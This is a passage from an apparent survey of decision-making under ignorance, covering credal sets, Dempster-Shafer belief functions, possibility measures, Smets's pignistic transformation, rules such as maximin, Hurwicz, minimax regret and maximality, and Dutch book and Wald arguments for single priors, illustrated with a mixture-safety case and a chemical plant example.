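Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, agrees with Norton that representing ignorance with a single uniform distribution confuses it with improbability. Someone who considers 20,000 word counts for Shakespeare's *The Tempest* equally likely gives each a probability of 1/20,000. Learning the exact count should then surprise them as much as learning something they had good reason to disbelieve, such as that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of a 1956 film.

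The same confusion can produce predictions from almost no information. In one version of the Doomsday argument, the r-th human ever born treats every birth rank as equally likely, given the total number N of humans who will ever live. With a prior proportional to 1/N, the posterior density of N is r/N², so N is below 20r with 95% probability. Benétreau-Dupin shows that a suitable infinite set of priors gives no such prediction.

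Norton rejected sets of probabilities (credal sets) partly because he thinks ignorance means holding none of the possible beliefs, not all of them at once. Benétreau-Dupin answers that an agent with a credal set holds only the beliefs that all its members share.

Norton also objects that sets of distributions fail his test of a claim and its denial. The test requires every distribution in the set to have a counterpart that swaps the value of each proposition with that of its denial. If a distribution gives France, Ireland and Great Britain 1/3 each, the counterpart gives them 2/3 each. These values add up to 2, so the counterpart is not a probability distribution. Benétreau-Dupin revises the test to apply to one proposition at a time, and the vacuous credal set passes this version. If one member of the set gives France a probability of 0.7, another must give it 0.3, but the counterpart for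 Ireland can be a different member.

An agent that uses that set cannot learn, so Benétreau-Dupin prefers smaller sets. His example has three distributions over three mutually exclusive propositions, each giving a different proposition 0.9 and the other two 0.05. Evidence that is 100 times as probable if the first proposition is true as if it is false raises that proposition's lowest probability from 0.05 to 0.84. But every distribution gives "the first or the second" a higher probability than "the first", which violates Norton's condition. Benétreau-Dupin points out that the ranges, 0.10 to 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.90, overlap. An agent that prefers one proposition to another only when their ranges do not overlap would have no preference, though he concedes that this rule is often too demanding. The small set also fails the revised test, since no distribution gives any of the propositions 0.95.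 His reply therefore works fully only for the set that prevents learning. This is a serious failure only if Norton's requirements are correct, and the bet on "land or sea" is a reason to doubt them.

### Dempster-Shafer theory

The statistician Arthur Dempster began a theory in the 1960s that drops additivity but keeps numbers, and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reviews it. A mass function m divides a total of 1 among sets of outcomes. Mass on a set represents evidence that the truth lies somewhere in the set, without favouring any part of it. Two numbers then describe the agent's attitude to a proposition A:

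- Belief, Bel(A), is the total mass on sets that lie entirely within A.
- Plausibility, Pl(A), is the total mass on sets that overlap A, which equals 1 − Bel(not A).

In the mixture case, suppose a gauge shows that the ratio is at most 2. The gauge works with probability 0.9, and if it is broken, its reading carries no information. The mass on "safe" is 0.9, and the other 0.1 stays on the whole set of outcomes, safe and unsafe together, so "safe" has a belief of 0.9 and a plausibility of 1. A Bayesian would need a prior for safety to divide the remaining 0.1. The agent computes a lower expectation by weighting the worst payoff in each set by the set's mass, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4.

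The vacuous belief function represents complete ignorance by assigning all the mass to the whole set of possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a misshapen coin from an archaeological dig. Someone who knows only that it will not land on its edge has a belief of 0 in heads, 0 in tails and 1 in "heads or tails". For a coin known to be fair, the belief is 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in tails. Norton objects that a belief of 0 is ambiguous, because it means ignorance if belief in the denial is also 0, but disbelief if belief in the denial is 1. This seems a minor problem, since the agent can check both values.

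Dempster's rule combines independent pieces of evidence. To combine two pieces, the agent multiplies each mass in one by each mass in the other and assigns the product to the overlap of the two sets. It discards products whose sets do not overlap and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If two gauges each work with probability 0.6 and both report a safe ratio, a mass of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 stays on the whole set, so belief in safety is 0.84. The lower expectation of running the process rises from −1.4 with one gauge to 0.04 with both.

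Every belief function corresponds to a credal set whose lowest and highest probabilities equal belief and plausibility, but the two theories update differently. Under Dempster's rule, an agent that starts in complete ignorance can learn, because combining the vacuous belief function with any evidence returns that evidence. An agent that updates a vacuous credal set by Bayes' rule cannot learn. The theories also differ in how they combine evidence. If two gauges each showed only that the probability of safety was at least 0.6, together they would still show only that. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.84 because it also uses the fact that the gauges fail independently.

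The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. In his example, two doctors agree that a patient has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. Both put a mass of 0.01 on a tumour, but one puts the other 0.99 on meningitis and the other doctor puts it on concussion. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calculates that the conflicting products add up to 0.9999. The only other product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for a tumour, which rescaling turns into 1. The agent is then certain of a diagnosis that both doctors considered very unlikely. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) gets the same certainty with masses of 0.9 and 0.1.

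A common defence of Dempster's rule is that one should check the amount of conflict before accepting the result, but *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that this does not repair the rule. A better defence is that the absurd result depends on treating fallible doctors as infallible. One doctor gives concussion a plausibility of 0 and the other gives meningitis a plausibility of 0, so if both are perfectly reliable, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. An agent can allow for unreliable reports by discounting them, which means moving part of each doctor's mass to the whole set. If each report has a 10% chance of being worthless, belief in a tumour falls to about 0.01, and meningitis and concussion get 0.47 each. Even with a 0.1% chance, belief in a tumour is only about 0.06.

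### Possibility measures and error rates

Possibility theory gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and at least one outcome must have 1. The possibility of a set is the highest possibility of any outcome in it, rather than the sum. The necessity of a set is 1 minus the possibility of its complement. Necessity is a belief function in which the sets with mass are nested, and possibility is the corresponding plausibility function.

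An ignorant agent gives possibility 1 to every outcome it cannot exclude. In the mixture case, "safe" and "unsafe" both have possibility 1 and necessity 0. The agent gets the same values whether it uses x or 1/x, because an event's possibility is the maximum over its outcomes and does not depend on the lengths of intervals.

*Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) reviews a method of learning from this starting point that limits how often the agent is confidently wrong. The motivation is a 2019 theorem by Balch and colleagues, which shows that any method that turns data into a continuous probability distribution will often give some false hypotheses a high probability. For example, suppose x is 2 and a gauge measures it with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.25. Whatever the gauge reads, an agent that starts with an even distribution over x will give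 a probability of at least 0.968 to the false hypothesis that x is not between 1.99 and 2.01.

A Bayesian can reply that such a narrow interval deserves a low probability when the gauge is imprecise. Martin argues that the problem also affects ordinary hypotheses. In 1,000 simulated data sets, a standard Bayesian method often gave high probability to a false claim about where a straight line crosses zero.

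Martin's method begins with the relative likelihood of each possible value: the probability of the data given that value, divided by the highest probability that any value gives them. The possibility of a value θ, after data z, is

π_z(θ) = P_θ(R(Z, θ) ≤ R(z, θ)),

where R is the relative likelihood and Z stands for the data that might have occurred if θ were true. In words, it is the chance of getting data that fit θ no better than the actual data do.

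If the gauge reads 1.5, a ratio of 2 is two standard deviations away. Readings at least that far from the truth occur 4.6% of the time, so a ratio of 2 has a possibility of 0.046. Higher ratios have lower possibilities, so "safe" has a necessity of about 0.954. With that as the lowest probability of safety, running the process has a lower expectation of about 0.7.

Whatever the true value is, the method gives it a possibility of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. So a false hypothesis gets a necessity above 0.95 at most 5% of the time, even if someone chooses the hypothesis after seeing the data. The guarantee needs no prior and holds for small samples, but it assumes the agent's model of the gauge's errors is right. It also describes the method's long-run performance, not the chance that this particular tank is safe.

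### Turning ignorance into a bet

Philippe Smets, who developed a variant of Dempster-Shafer theory, thought that an agent should bet according to probabilities even if its beliefs are not probabilities. Otherwise, someone could offer it a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. His agent keeps its belief function until it has to choose, and then applies the pignistic transformation, which divides the mass on each set equally among the outcomes in it:

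BetP(c) = Σ m(A) / |A|,

where the sum covers every set A that contains the outcome c, and |A| is the number of outcomes in A. Smets argued that converting a weighted average of two mass functions should give the same weighted average of their converted probabilities, and showed that only this transformation does so.

For the vacuous function, the transformation is the principle of indifference, so the agent's probabilities again depend on how it lists the outcomes. The table shows the mixture case with two and three outcomes, first without evidence and then with a single gauge that works with probability 0.6 and reports a safe ratio.

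| Outcomes listed | Evidence | Probability of safety | Expected utility of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe; unsafe | None | 1/2 | −2 |
| Up to 1; from 1 to 2; above 2 | None | 2/3 | −1 |
| Safe; unsafe | One gauge | 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Up to 1; from 1 to 2; above 2 | One gauge | 0.6 + 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.867 | +0.2 |

With the gauge, the agent refuses to run the process when the agent lists two outcomes but runs it when the agent lists three, although the extra distinction does not affect the payoffs. Denœux illustrates this with an investor who gives three economic scenarios equal probability and chooses a stock. If the investor splits one scenario according to whether there is life on Mars, a different stock becomes the best choice, and learning that Mars is lifeless then changes the decision back.

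Smets answered that the agent must choose a "betting frame", the list of outcomes relevant to the bet, before applying the transformation. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) gives a case where the wrong frame leads to an error. Denœux objects that it is not always clear how to choose the frame. A different conversion, which makes probabilities proportional to plausibilities, also depends on the frame. With the single gauge, it gives safety a probability of 0.71 if the agent lists two outcomes and 0.83 if it lists three.

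According to Denœux, Nic Wilson proved that the pignistic expected utility ranges from the lower expectation to the upper one, depending on how an agent subdivides its outcomes. In the mixture case with no evidence, those limits are −5 and 1, so an agent can justify either decision by choosing how to subdivide the outcomes.

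## Decision rules and the caution they produce

Smets's agent turns its beliefs into a single probability before it acts. An agent that instead keeps a set of distributions has a range of expected utilities for each option, so it needs a rule for comparing the ranges. Suppose that, in the mixture case, the agent's probability of safety runs from 5/8 to 15/16, the values that come from even distributions over the ratio and its inverse. Running the process then has an expected utility between −1.25 and +0.625, and refusing has an expected utility of 0. Agents with these beliefs can act differently if they follow different rules.

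### Rules that rank every option

The maximin expected utility rule chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. The agent refuses because accepting has a lower expectation of −1.25, while refusing has one of 0. With the vacuous credal set, an option's lower expectation is its worst payoff.

*Maxmin expected utility* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) derives the rule from conditions on an agent's preferences. Most of these also hold for an agent with a single prior, including the condition that it can compare any two options. The main change is to the independence axiom, under which an agent that prefers one option to another must keep that preference when it mixes each, in the same proportion, with a third. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only if the third option is equally good whatever happens. They also assume that if two options are equally good, a half-and-half mixture is at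 least as good as either.

Ellsberg's urn shows why someone might weaken independence. A bet on blue and a bet on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0. A half-and-half mixture is worth 1/2 if the marble is either blue or yellow, so its expected value is 1/3 under every distribution. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) uses a similar example to argue that an agent can treat two uncertain options as equal and still prefer a mixture that hedges between them.

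The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule in 1951. The agent gives the best case a fixed weight w and the worst case a weight of 1 − w. For the range above, running the process scores 0.625w − 1.25(1 − w), which is positive if w is more than 2/3. With the vacuous set, the score is w − 5(1 − w) = 6w − 5. This is the ordinary formula for expected utility, with the agent's optimism, w, in place of the missing probability of safety.

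Under minimax regret, which Savage discussed in the same year, the agent chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret under a distribution is how far its expected utility falls short of the best option's. Running the process has its largest regret, 1.25, when the probability of safety is 5/8. Refusing has its largest regret, 0.625, when that probability is 15/16, so the agent refuses. If the range were 0.8 to 0.95, the largest regrets would be 0.2 for running and 0.7 for refusing, so the agent would run the process, whereas a maximin agent would still refuse.

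### Rules that can permit several options

An option is E-admissible if at least one distribution in the set gives it the highest expected utility. Maximality permits an option unless some other option is better under every distribution. Both rules permit either act in the mixture case, because refusing is better if the probability of safety is 5/8 and running is better if it is 15/16.

The two rules can disagree when there is a third option. Suppose the agent can also run half a batch at an extra cost of 0.1, for an expected utility of 3p − 2.6. This is better than running the whole batch if p is 5/8, and better than refusing if p is 15/16, so maximality permits it. But refusing is better whenever p is at most 5/6, and running the whole batch is better whenever p is higher, so half a batch is not E-admissible. Tossing a fair coin to decide between a whole batch and none would give 3p − 2.5,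 which is always 0.1 better than running half a batch. A commenter in the forum exchange *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions* finds it somewhat implausible that an agent must prefer such a coin toss to a third option when it prefers neither of the acts the coin decides between to that option, but grants that denying this has drawbacks.

*Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the rules on bets about a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads, another pays 4 on tails, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The agent can also take a certain 2.35. Maximin chooses the certain payment because the third bet, which has the next-highest lower expectation, guarantees an expected value of only 2.28. But for every possible chance of heads, at least one of the bets has an expected value of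 2.4 or more. E-admissibility therefore rules out the certain payment, since no distribution makes it the best choice, while maximality still permits it.

Troffaes also points out that narrowing the set can only reduce the options that maximality and E-admissibility permit, so these rules give more guidance as the agent learns. Maximin usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance.

Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, used unanimity differently. His agent may be unable to compare two options, but it keeps its status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution. According to *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), Bewley added this inertia assumption to prevent a series of mutually inconsistent decisions. In the mixture case, his agent leaves an idle process idle and a running one running, whereas a maximin agent would shut down the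 running process.

| Rule | Safety between 5/8 and 15/16 | Vacuous set |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | Refuse | Refuse |
| Hurwicz, with weight w on the best case | Run if w > 2/3 | Run if w > 5/6 |
| Minimax regret | Refuse | Refuse |
| E-admissibility | Either | Either |
| Maximality | Either | Either |
| Bewley's rule | Keep the status quo | Keep the status quo |

"Either" means that the agent cannot rank the two acts, not that it considers them equally good. If it considered them equal, a small improvement to one would make it prefer that one. But raising the payoff of a safe batch from 1 to 1.1 still leaves running worse than refusing if the probability of safety is 5/8, so the agent remains undecided. Jon Williamson objects that this indecision leads to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that one purpose of credal sets is to represent options that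 an agent cannot compare. That defends the set as a description of belief, but an agent still has to act, and its caution depends on how it chooses when it is undecided.

### Counting safe trials

Evidence makes the differences easier to measure. Suppose each batch has the same unknown chance of being safe, and the agent can test batches without penalty before deciding whether to run one in earnest. We can then calculate how many safe tests in a row it needs.

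For a single beta prior with parameters α and β, the probability that the next batch is safe is (α + n) / (α + β + n) after n safe tests and no failures. The agent runs the process if this is more than 5/6, which means that

6(α + n) > 5(α + β + n), or n > 5β − α.

With the uniform prior (α = β = 1), n must be more than 4, so the agent needs five safe tests. With the Jeffreys prior (α = β = 1/2), n must be more than 2, so it needs three. The Haldane prior is the limit as α and β both shrink to 0. Under this prior, the process is almost certainly either always safe or never safe, so one safe test is enough.

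A maximin agent using Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 decides using the most pessimistic prior in its set, which in the limit has α = 0 and β = 2. It therefore needs at least eleven safe tests (n > 10) before it runs the process. With the vacuous set, belief inertia keeps the lower expectation of running the process at −5 however many tests succeed, so the agent never runs it.

If the loss from an unsafe batch is L instead of 5, the same calculation gives n > Lβ − α. The table includes a loss of 500 for comparison.

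| Starting beliefs | Safe tests needed, loss of 5 | Safe tests needed, loss of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane prior | 1 | 1 |
| Jeffreys prior | 3 | 250 |
| Uniform prior | 5 | 500 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model (s = 2), maximin | 11 | 1,001 |
| Vacuous set, maximin | Never | Never |

The first three agents all maximize expected utility with a single prior that treats safe and unsafe batches alike, yet one of them trusts one safe test however large the loss. Which prior an agent uses can therefore matter as much as whether it uses one prior or a set of them. An agent with the prior α = 0.001 and β = 2, for example, would wait for ten safe tests, only one fewer than the maximin agent.

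The decision rule matters just as much. After n safe tests, Walley's model with s = 2 gives probabilities from n/(n + 2) to 1 that the next run is safe. An agent that weights the best and worst cases equally uses their average, (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same probability that a uniform prior gives, so the agent needs five safe tests before it runs the process. An agent using minimax regret also needs five, and one that considers only the best case needs none. Under maximality, the agent may run the process from the start but is not required to until the eleventh safe test.

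### When the worst case favours drastic action

The maximin agent looks cautious in the mixture case because refusing has a guaranteed payoff. But the rule can also recommend drastic action. Suppose an agent controls a chemical plant that may have a dangerous fault. Leaving the plant alone results in no loss if there is no fault and a loss of 8 if there is one. Wrecking the plant results in a loss of 7 either way, so maximin recommends wrecking it.

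A maximin agent with the vacuous set wrecks the plant without any evidence of a fault, because wrecking it gives a certain −7 and leaving it alone has a worst case of −8. If the agent knows that the probability of a fault is at most 3/8, leaving the plant alone has a lower expectation of −8 × 3/8 = −3, so it does that instead. It switches to wrecking the plant when the highest probability of a fault passes 7/8. Widening the set therefore makes the agent more destructive here, although it might seem the humbler choice.

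Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, gives a milder example. Two people find a plastic bag in a park, and one offers the other a deal. The second person pays a penny if the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain letters on it in green ink, and receives a million pounds otherwise. Under maximin, the second person should turn the deal down, and Schwarz concludes that maximin is a terrible rule. But maximin rejects the deal only if the set includes distributions that make the tetrahedron almost certain. If its probability is capped at 99%, the deal's lowest expected value is about £10,000. The example is a stronger objection to the vacuous set than to maximin with a set that reflects what people know about bags in parks.

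Other rules treat the plant differently. An agent that minimizes regret leaves it alone even with the vacuous set, since doing so loses at most 1 more than the best act would have, while wrecking it may lose 7 more. An agent using Hurwicz's rule leaves it alone if it gives the best case a weight of more than 1/8. With the vacuous set, maximality permits either act.

Bewley's agent leaves the plant standing if that is the status quo. If demolition has begun and the agent treats continuing it as the status quo, it demolishes the plant. The payoffs do not determine which status quo is correct, so whoever defines it also determines what the agent does.

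Gilboa and colleagues show that maximin treats the certain option as the default. They begin with an agent that, like Bewley's, prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution. Such preferences are incomplete, but the agent eventually has to decide, so they add a principle called Default to Certainty: the agent chooses a certain option over an uncertain one unless the uncertain option has at least as high an expected utility under every distribution. They prove that, given some standard conditions, the completed preferences are exactly those of maximin expected utility. The certain option is refusing in the mixture case and wrecking in the plant case, so maximin favours inaction only when inaction has a known outcome.

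Gilboa and colleagues concede that this principle is extreme. They mention that an agent could instead use a smaller set for decisions than for judging which preferences the evidence proves. In the plant case, this could lower the highest fault probability from 1 to 3/8, but the agent would again need a reason for its choice of the smaller set.

### Conditions that conflict

One might hope to find the right rule by listing what any reasonable rule should do. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum that became a book chapter in 1954, tried this for complete ignorance. The mathematician John Milnor compared maximin, Hurwicz's rule, minimax regret and the rule of giving every state equal probability, where a state is one of the ways the world might be. He found that each rule follows from some set of plausible conditions and that no rule satisfies all of them. Three of his conditions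 cause most of the trouble:

- Splitting a state into two duplicates should not change how the agent ranks the options.
- Adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state should not change the ranking.
- Adding a new option should not change how the agent ranks the old ones.

Changes to the plant case can break each condition in turn. Suppose an insurer will pay 8 if there is a fault, whatever the agent does. Leaving the plant alone now yields 0 in either state, while wrecking it yields +1 if there is a fault and −7 if there isn't. A maximin agent with the vacuous set switches to leaving the plant alone, although the insurance adds the same amount to both acts. Hurwicz's agent also switches if it gives the best case a weight of less than 1/8.

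Minimax regret passes that test but fails when the agent gets a new option. Suppose the agent can also order an overhaul that costs 20 if there is no fault and nothing if there is one. If there is a fault, leaving the plant alone is now 8 worse than the best option, while wrecking it is at most 7 worse whether or not there is a fault. Adding the overhaul therefore makes the agent switch from leaving the plant alone to wrecking it, even though it does not order the overhaul.

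The rule of equal probabilities passes both tests but depends on how the agent divides the states. With two states, "fault" and "no fault", leaving the plant alone has an expected cost of 4, so the agent leaves it. If the agent splits "fault" into eight kinds that all cost the same, the probability of a fault becomes 8/9 and the expected cost rises to 7.1, so the agent wrecks the plant.

An agent that also accepts some more basic conditions must give up one of the three. Suppose the agent can leave the plant alone, which yields 0 or −8, or take a certain loss of 4. Adding 4 to both options in the fault state gives 0 or −4 for the first and −4 or 0 for the second. These are mirror images, and an agent that knows nothing about the states has no reason to prefer either. Leaving the plant alone must therefore be as good as a certain loss of 4, and so better than a certain loss of 7. The same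 reasoning for nine states gives each of them a weight of 1/9. An agent must therefore use equal probabilities, which break the first condition, if it accepts the second and third conditions, treats unknown states alike, has transitive preferences and prefers what is better in every state.

### Gustafsson's defence of equal weights

A supporter of maximin can reject the condition about adding equal amounts, because the insurance removes the agent's uncertainty about the cost of leaving the plant alone. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, derives a conflict without that condition. He uses a stronger dominance principle, which says that an agent should prefer one option to another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. His proof needs three states and three options.

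| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A and B each give the same payoff in state 2 as in state 3. If splitting a state makes no difference, the agent can merge these two, which leaves payoffs of 2 and 1 for A and of 1 and 2 for B. Swapping the two remaining states turns A into B, so A and B are equally good. Swapping states 1 and 3 in the original problem turns B into C, so B and C are also equally good. By transitivity, A is as good as C. But C is better than A in state 2 and the same elsewhere, so the agent should prefer C.

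Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret all violate the stronger dominance principle. Under minimax regret, adding an option can also change the ranking of the existing ones. Gustafsson considers the other conditions more plausible than the condition about splitting states. He concludes that every plausible rule for complete ignorance depends on how the agent divides the states, so this dependence is not an objection specific to equal probabilities.

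Hurwicz had used a similar argument for a different purpose. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) reconstructs his proof, which assumes a weaker dominance principle and keeps the condition about splitting. Under these assumptions, only an option's best and worst payoffs can matter. An act that causes a disaster in one of a thousand states is then as good as an act that causes it in 999, provided that both acts have the same best payoff and the same worst payoff. The post's author likes Hurwicz's general approach but now finds this focus on the best and worst cases too restrictive.

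Maximality may block the proof because it does not rank every pair of options. With the vacuous set, it treats A and B as incomparable instead of equally good, so the proof cannot start. Gustafsson anticipates this objection and answers that every advantage of one mirror image is matched by an equal advantage of the other, so there is no rational basis for treating them as incomparable. This seems right if the agent's ignorance of the states is perfectly symmetrical, but an agent that is unsure whether its evidence is balanced can reasonably decline to compare them.

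*A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason* (Sinn, 1980) gives a more direct argument for equal probabilities. In the plant case, suppose one ticket yields 0 if there is no fault and −8 if there is, and a second ticket yields the reverse. An agent that has no idea which state is more plausible must consider the tickets equally good. By the independence axiom, tossing a fair coin to choose between them is as good as having the first ticket. The coin toss gives each payoff a known chance of 1/2 whether or not there is a fault, so the first ticket must be worth as much as a gamble with known, equal chances.

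This argument assumes the form of independence that Gilboa and Schmeidler reject. Their agent values each ticket at −8 but the coin toss at −4, because the toss hedges between the two. Sinn treats a preference for the toss as a mistake. This view has some merit, because the hedge exists only before the toss. Once the coin has landed, the agent holds one of the tickets and again values it at −8.

The remaining difficulty with assigning equal probabilities is deciding what counts as a distinct state. Gustafsson considers treating two states as distinct only if, for some possible option, the agent is not rationally required to regard its outcomes in the two states as equally good. He admits that this would probably increase the number of states enormously, and he does not claim to solve the problem.

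Schwarz objects that the proposal could give terrible advice. Suppose someone has seen a thousand ravens, all black, and can bet on whether the next one will be black. A raven could be many colours other than black, and the outcomes of some options could depend on the exact colour. Giving each colour equal probability would then favour betting against black. The thousand observations would not help, because giving equal probability to every sequence of colours makes each raven's colour independent of the colours before it.

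Schwarz also notes that philosophers have disputed several of Gustafsson's conditions. Some think that a person who dislikes risk can reasonably violate the dominance principle, and that a polite guest's ranking of two options can depend on what else is available. Schwarz replies on Gustafsson's behalf that the conflict also arises for an agent that cares only about its own immediate pleasure, and that neither objection applies to such an agent.

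A better division might, as Roger White suggests, give equal probability to states only when the evidence favors none of them over the others. Schwarz thinks this could work but would no longer be a rule for agents without probabilities, because it would require them to form degrees of belief and then maximize expected utility. In Schwarz's view, an agent can always assign at least vague probabilities, and the failure of the other rules helps explain why it should.

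### From indeterminate belief to maximality

Maximality avoids these conflicts by leaving many options unranked. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni adopts it for people whose beliefs are too indeterminate to be represented by a single probability. In 2026, several entries in an essay competition accepted that beliefs can be indeterminate but denied that maximality follows from this.

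The fullest of these, *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, accepts that an agent should prefer an option that is better under every distribution, but holds that the agent can have reason to favour one option even when neither meets that standard. Suppose an act's expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from very slightly below 0 to 1,000,000. Maximality permits doing nothing, however large the upper end is, but requires the act if a tiny piece of evidence moves the lower end just above 0. In the mixture case, it permits refusal when the range of safety is 0.833 to 0.99 but forbids it when the lower end rises to 0.834, even though DiGiovanni grants that the edges of such a set are vague.

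The essay proposes that preference should come in degrees. One simple version compares the midpoints of the two ranges of expected value. When safety is between 0.833 and 0.99, the midpoint for running the process is about +0.47, so the agent runs it, and a small shift in either end of that range makes little difference. When safety is between 5/8 and 15/16, the midpoint is about −0.31, so the agent refuses.

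A commenter replied that nothing in a credal set makes one member an outlier, because each distribution is one admissible way to fill in what the evidence leaves open, and the set does not specify how much weight each deserves. If the members disagree about which act is better, the evidence favours neither, and maximality correctly ranks neither above the other. The essayist answered that people can tell plausible distributions from implausible ones, and that it would be surprising if they could make only a yes-or-no distinction. The commenter is right about a bare credal set, since counting how many members favour an act would require a measure over the set, which would bring back the problem of wine and water. The essayist's answer applies to an agent whose beliefs have more structure, such as the weights that Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed.

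Comparing midpoints needs no such measure, but one of the competition's judges pointed out that it violates independence. In one example from the discussion, act A has expected values of 1, −1, −1 and −1 under the four extreme distributions, and act B has 0, 0, 0 and −2. The midpoints are 0 for A and −1 for B. Suppose both acts are combined with a background prospect worth −1, −1, 1 and 1. A's values become 0, −2, 0 and 0, and B's become −1, −1, 1 and −1, so the midpoints are now −1 for A and 0 for B, and the ranking reverses. The author replied that such reversals happen only where maximality gives no ranking, and that the same background can reasonably affect the two totals differently. An agent that uses midpoints would still have to consider prospects that its choice cannot affect.

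*A note against the maximality rule* criticizes the rule for using only the extremes of the set. This is true but is a weak objection, because the members in between are weighted averages of the extremes. If one act has the higher expected value under every extreme member, it also does under every average. The note also restates maximality as a principle of caution that requires an act's most pessimistic case to be better than the alternative's most optimistic case. That is a stricter test, which Troffaes calls interval dominance. It would not even rank running the process above running it and throwing away 0.1, because the two ranges of expected value overlap.

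In reply to the complaint that maximality permits too much, DiGiovanni blames impartial consequentialism for asking people to weigh all the consequences of their acts for everyone. This may explain why maximality gives so little guidance about the far future, but it does not answer the objection about vetoes, which arises even for a single tank. Another reply in the discussion is that the endpoints may be so vague that an agent has no reason to think the upper one is further from 0 than the lower one. Comparing midpoints would then be no more informative than maximality. That may well be true of decisions about the far future, but in the mixture case the agent knows the payoffs and can at least compare a possible loss of 0.002 with a possible gain of 0.94.

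## The case for one best guess

Subjective Bayesians accept that evidence may not pick out one prior, but hold that a rational agent must act as if it had just one. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, points out that this requirement does not limit how many priors are reasonable. Two agents with the same information may therefore reach different decisions in the mixture case, and an agent is irrational only if no probability fits its choices.

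This position avoids the paradoxes of parameterization, because an agent with a uniform prior over x and one with a uniform prior over 1/x have different opinions. But it gives no grounds for criticizing a foolish prior, such as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic one.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

The Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, uses betting prices to defend the laws of probability. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if the mixture is safe and another pays 1 if it is unsafe, and an agent will buy or sell the first for 0.7 and the second for 0.4. Someone can sell the agent both tickets for 1.1. Exactly one pays, so the agent loses 0.1 whatever the ratio is. If the prices were 0.5 and 0.4, someone could buy both tickets from the agent for 0.9, and the agent would again lose 0.1. The agent avoids a certain loss only if the two prices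 add up to 1.

Conversely, no finite combination of bets can guarantee a loss for an agent whose prices are probabilities. Each bet has an expected value of 0 under those probabilities, so the combination does too, but a combination that lost in every case would have a negative expected value.

The Dutch book argument assumes that payoffs are in units of utility, that a package of bets is worth the sum of its parts, and that the agent has one price at which it will both buy and sell each bet. Supporters of credal sets reject the last assumption. If the probability of safety ranges from 0.7 to 0.9, Walley's agent pays at most 0.7 for the ticket on "safe" and at most 0.1 for the ticket on "unsafe", so it pays no more than 0.8 in total if it buys them separately. The argument shows that an agent with a single price for each bet must set those prices as probabilities, but not that it must have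 single prices.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reviews a related result, the standard justification for Bayesian updating in economics. If an agent maximizes expected utility both before and after it receives a signal, and its later preferences agree with its earlier plans, then it behaves as if it used Bayes' rule with a possibly wrong view of how signals arise.

### Wald's complete class theorem

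In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald found an argument that is based on comparing policies and does not depend on prices. A policy assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. It is undominated if no other policy is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Wald proved that, under certain conditions, every undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some prior.

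For example, suppose the agent in the mixture case can use the test strip that passes 90% of safe mixtures and 30% of unsafe ones.

| Policy | Expected payoff if safe | Expected payoff if unsafe | Prior probabilities of safety that make it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never run | 0 | 0 | Up to 0.625 |
| Run if the strip passes | 0.9 | −1.5 | 0.625 to 0.972 |
| Always run | 1 | −5 | 0.972 or more |
| Run if the strip fails | 0.1 | −3.5 | None |

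Running only if the strip fails is worse in both states than running only if it passes, and no prior recommends it.

The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in the different states. An agent that can choose between policies at random can achieve any weighted average of these points, so the achievable points form a convex set. If a policy is undominated, a line (or a plane, with more states) passes through its point and separates the achievable points from those that would be better than it. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the states, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the prior.

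This version assumes finitely many states, actions and observations, and an agent that can randomize and knows how likely each observation is in each state. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions and may allow policies that are best only in the limit of a sequence of priors.

The theorem does not rule out maximin. A maximin agent with the vacuous credal set never runs the process, which is also the best policy for a precise agent whose prior probability of safety is 0.5. But the prior that fits a maximin agent's behaviour can change from one decision to the next. The agent refuses an even-odds bet on "safe", as if it thought the mixture was probably unsafe, and also refuses an even-odds bet on "unsafe", as if it thought the mixture was probably safe. The theorem requires a single prior only within a problem, so the objection to maximin needs a problem that contains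 both choices.

### Elga's two bets

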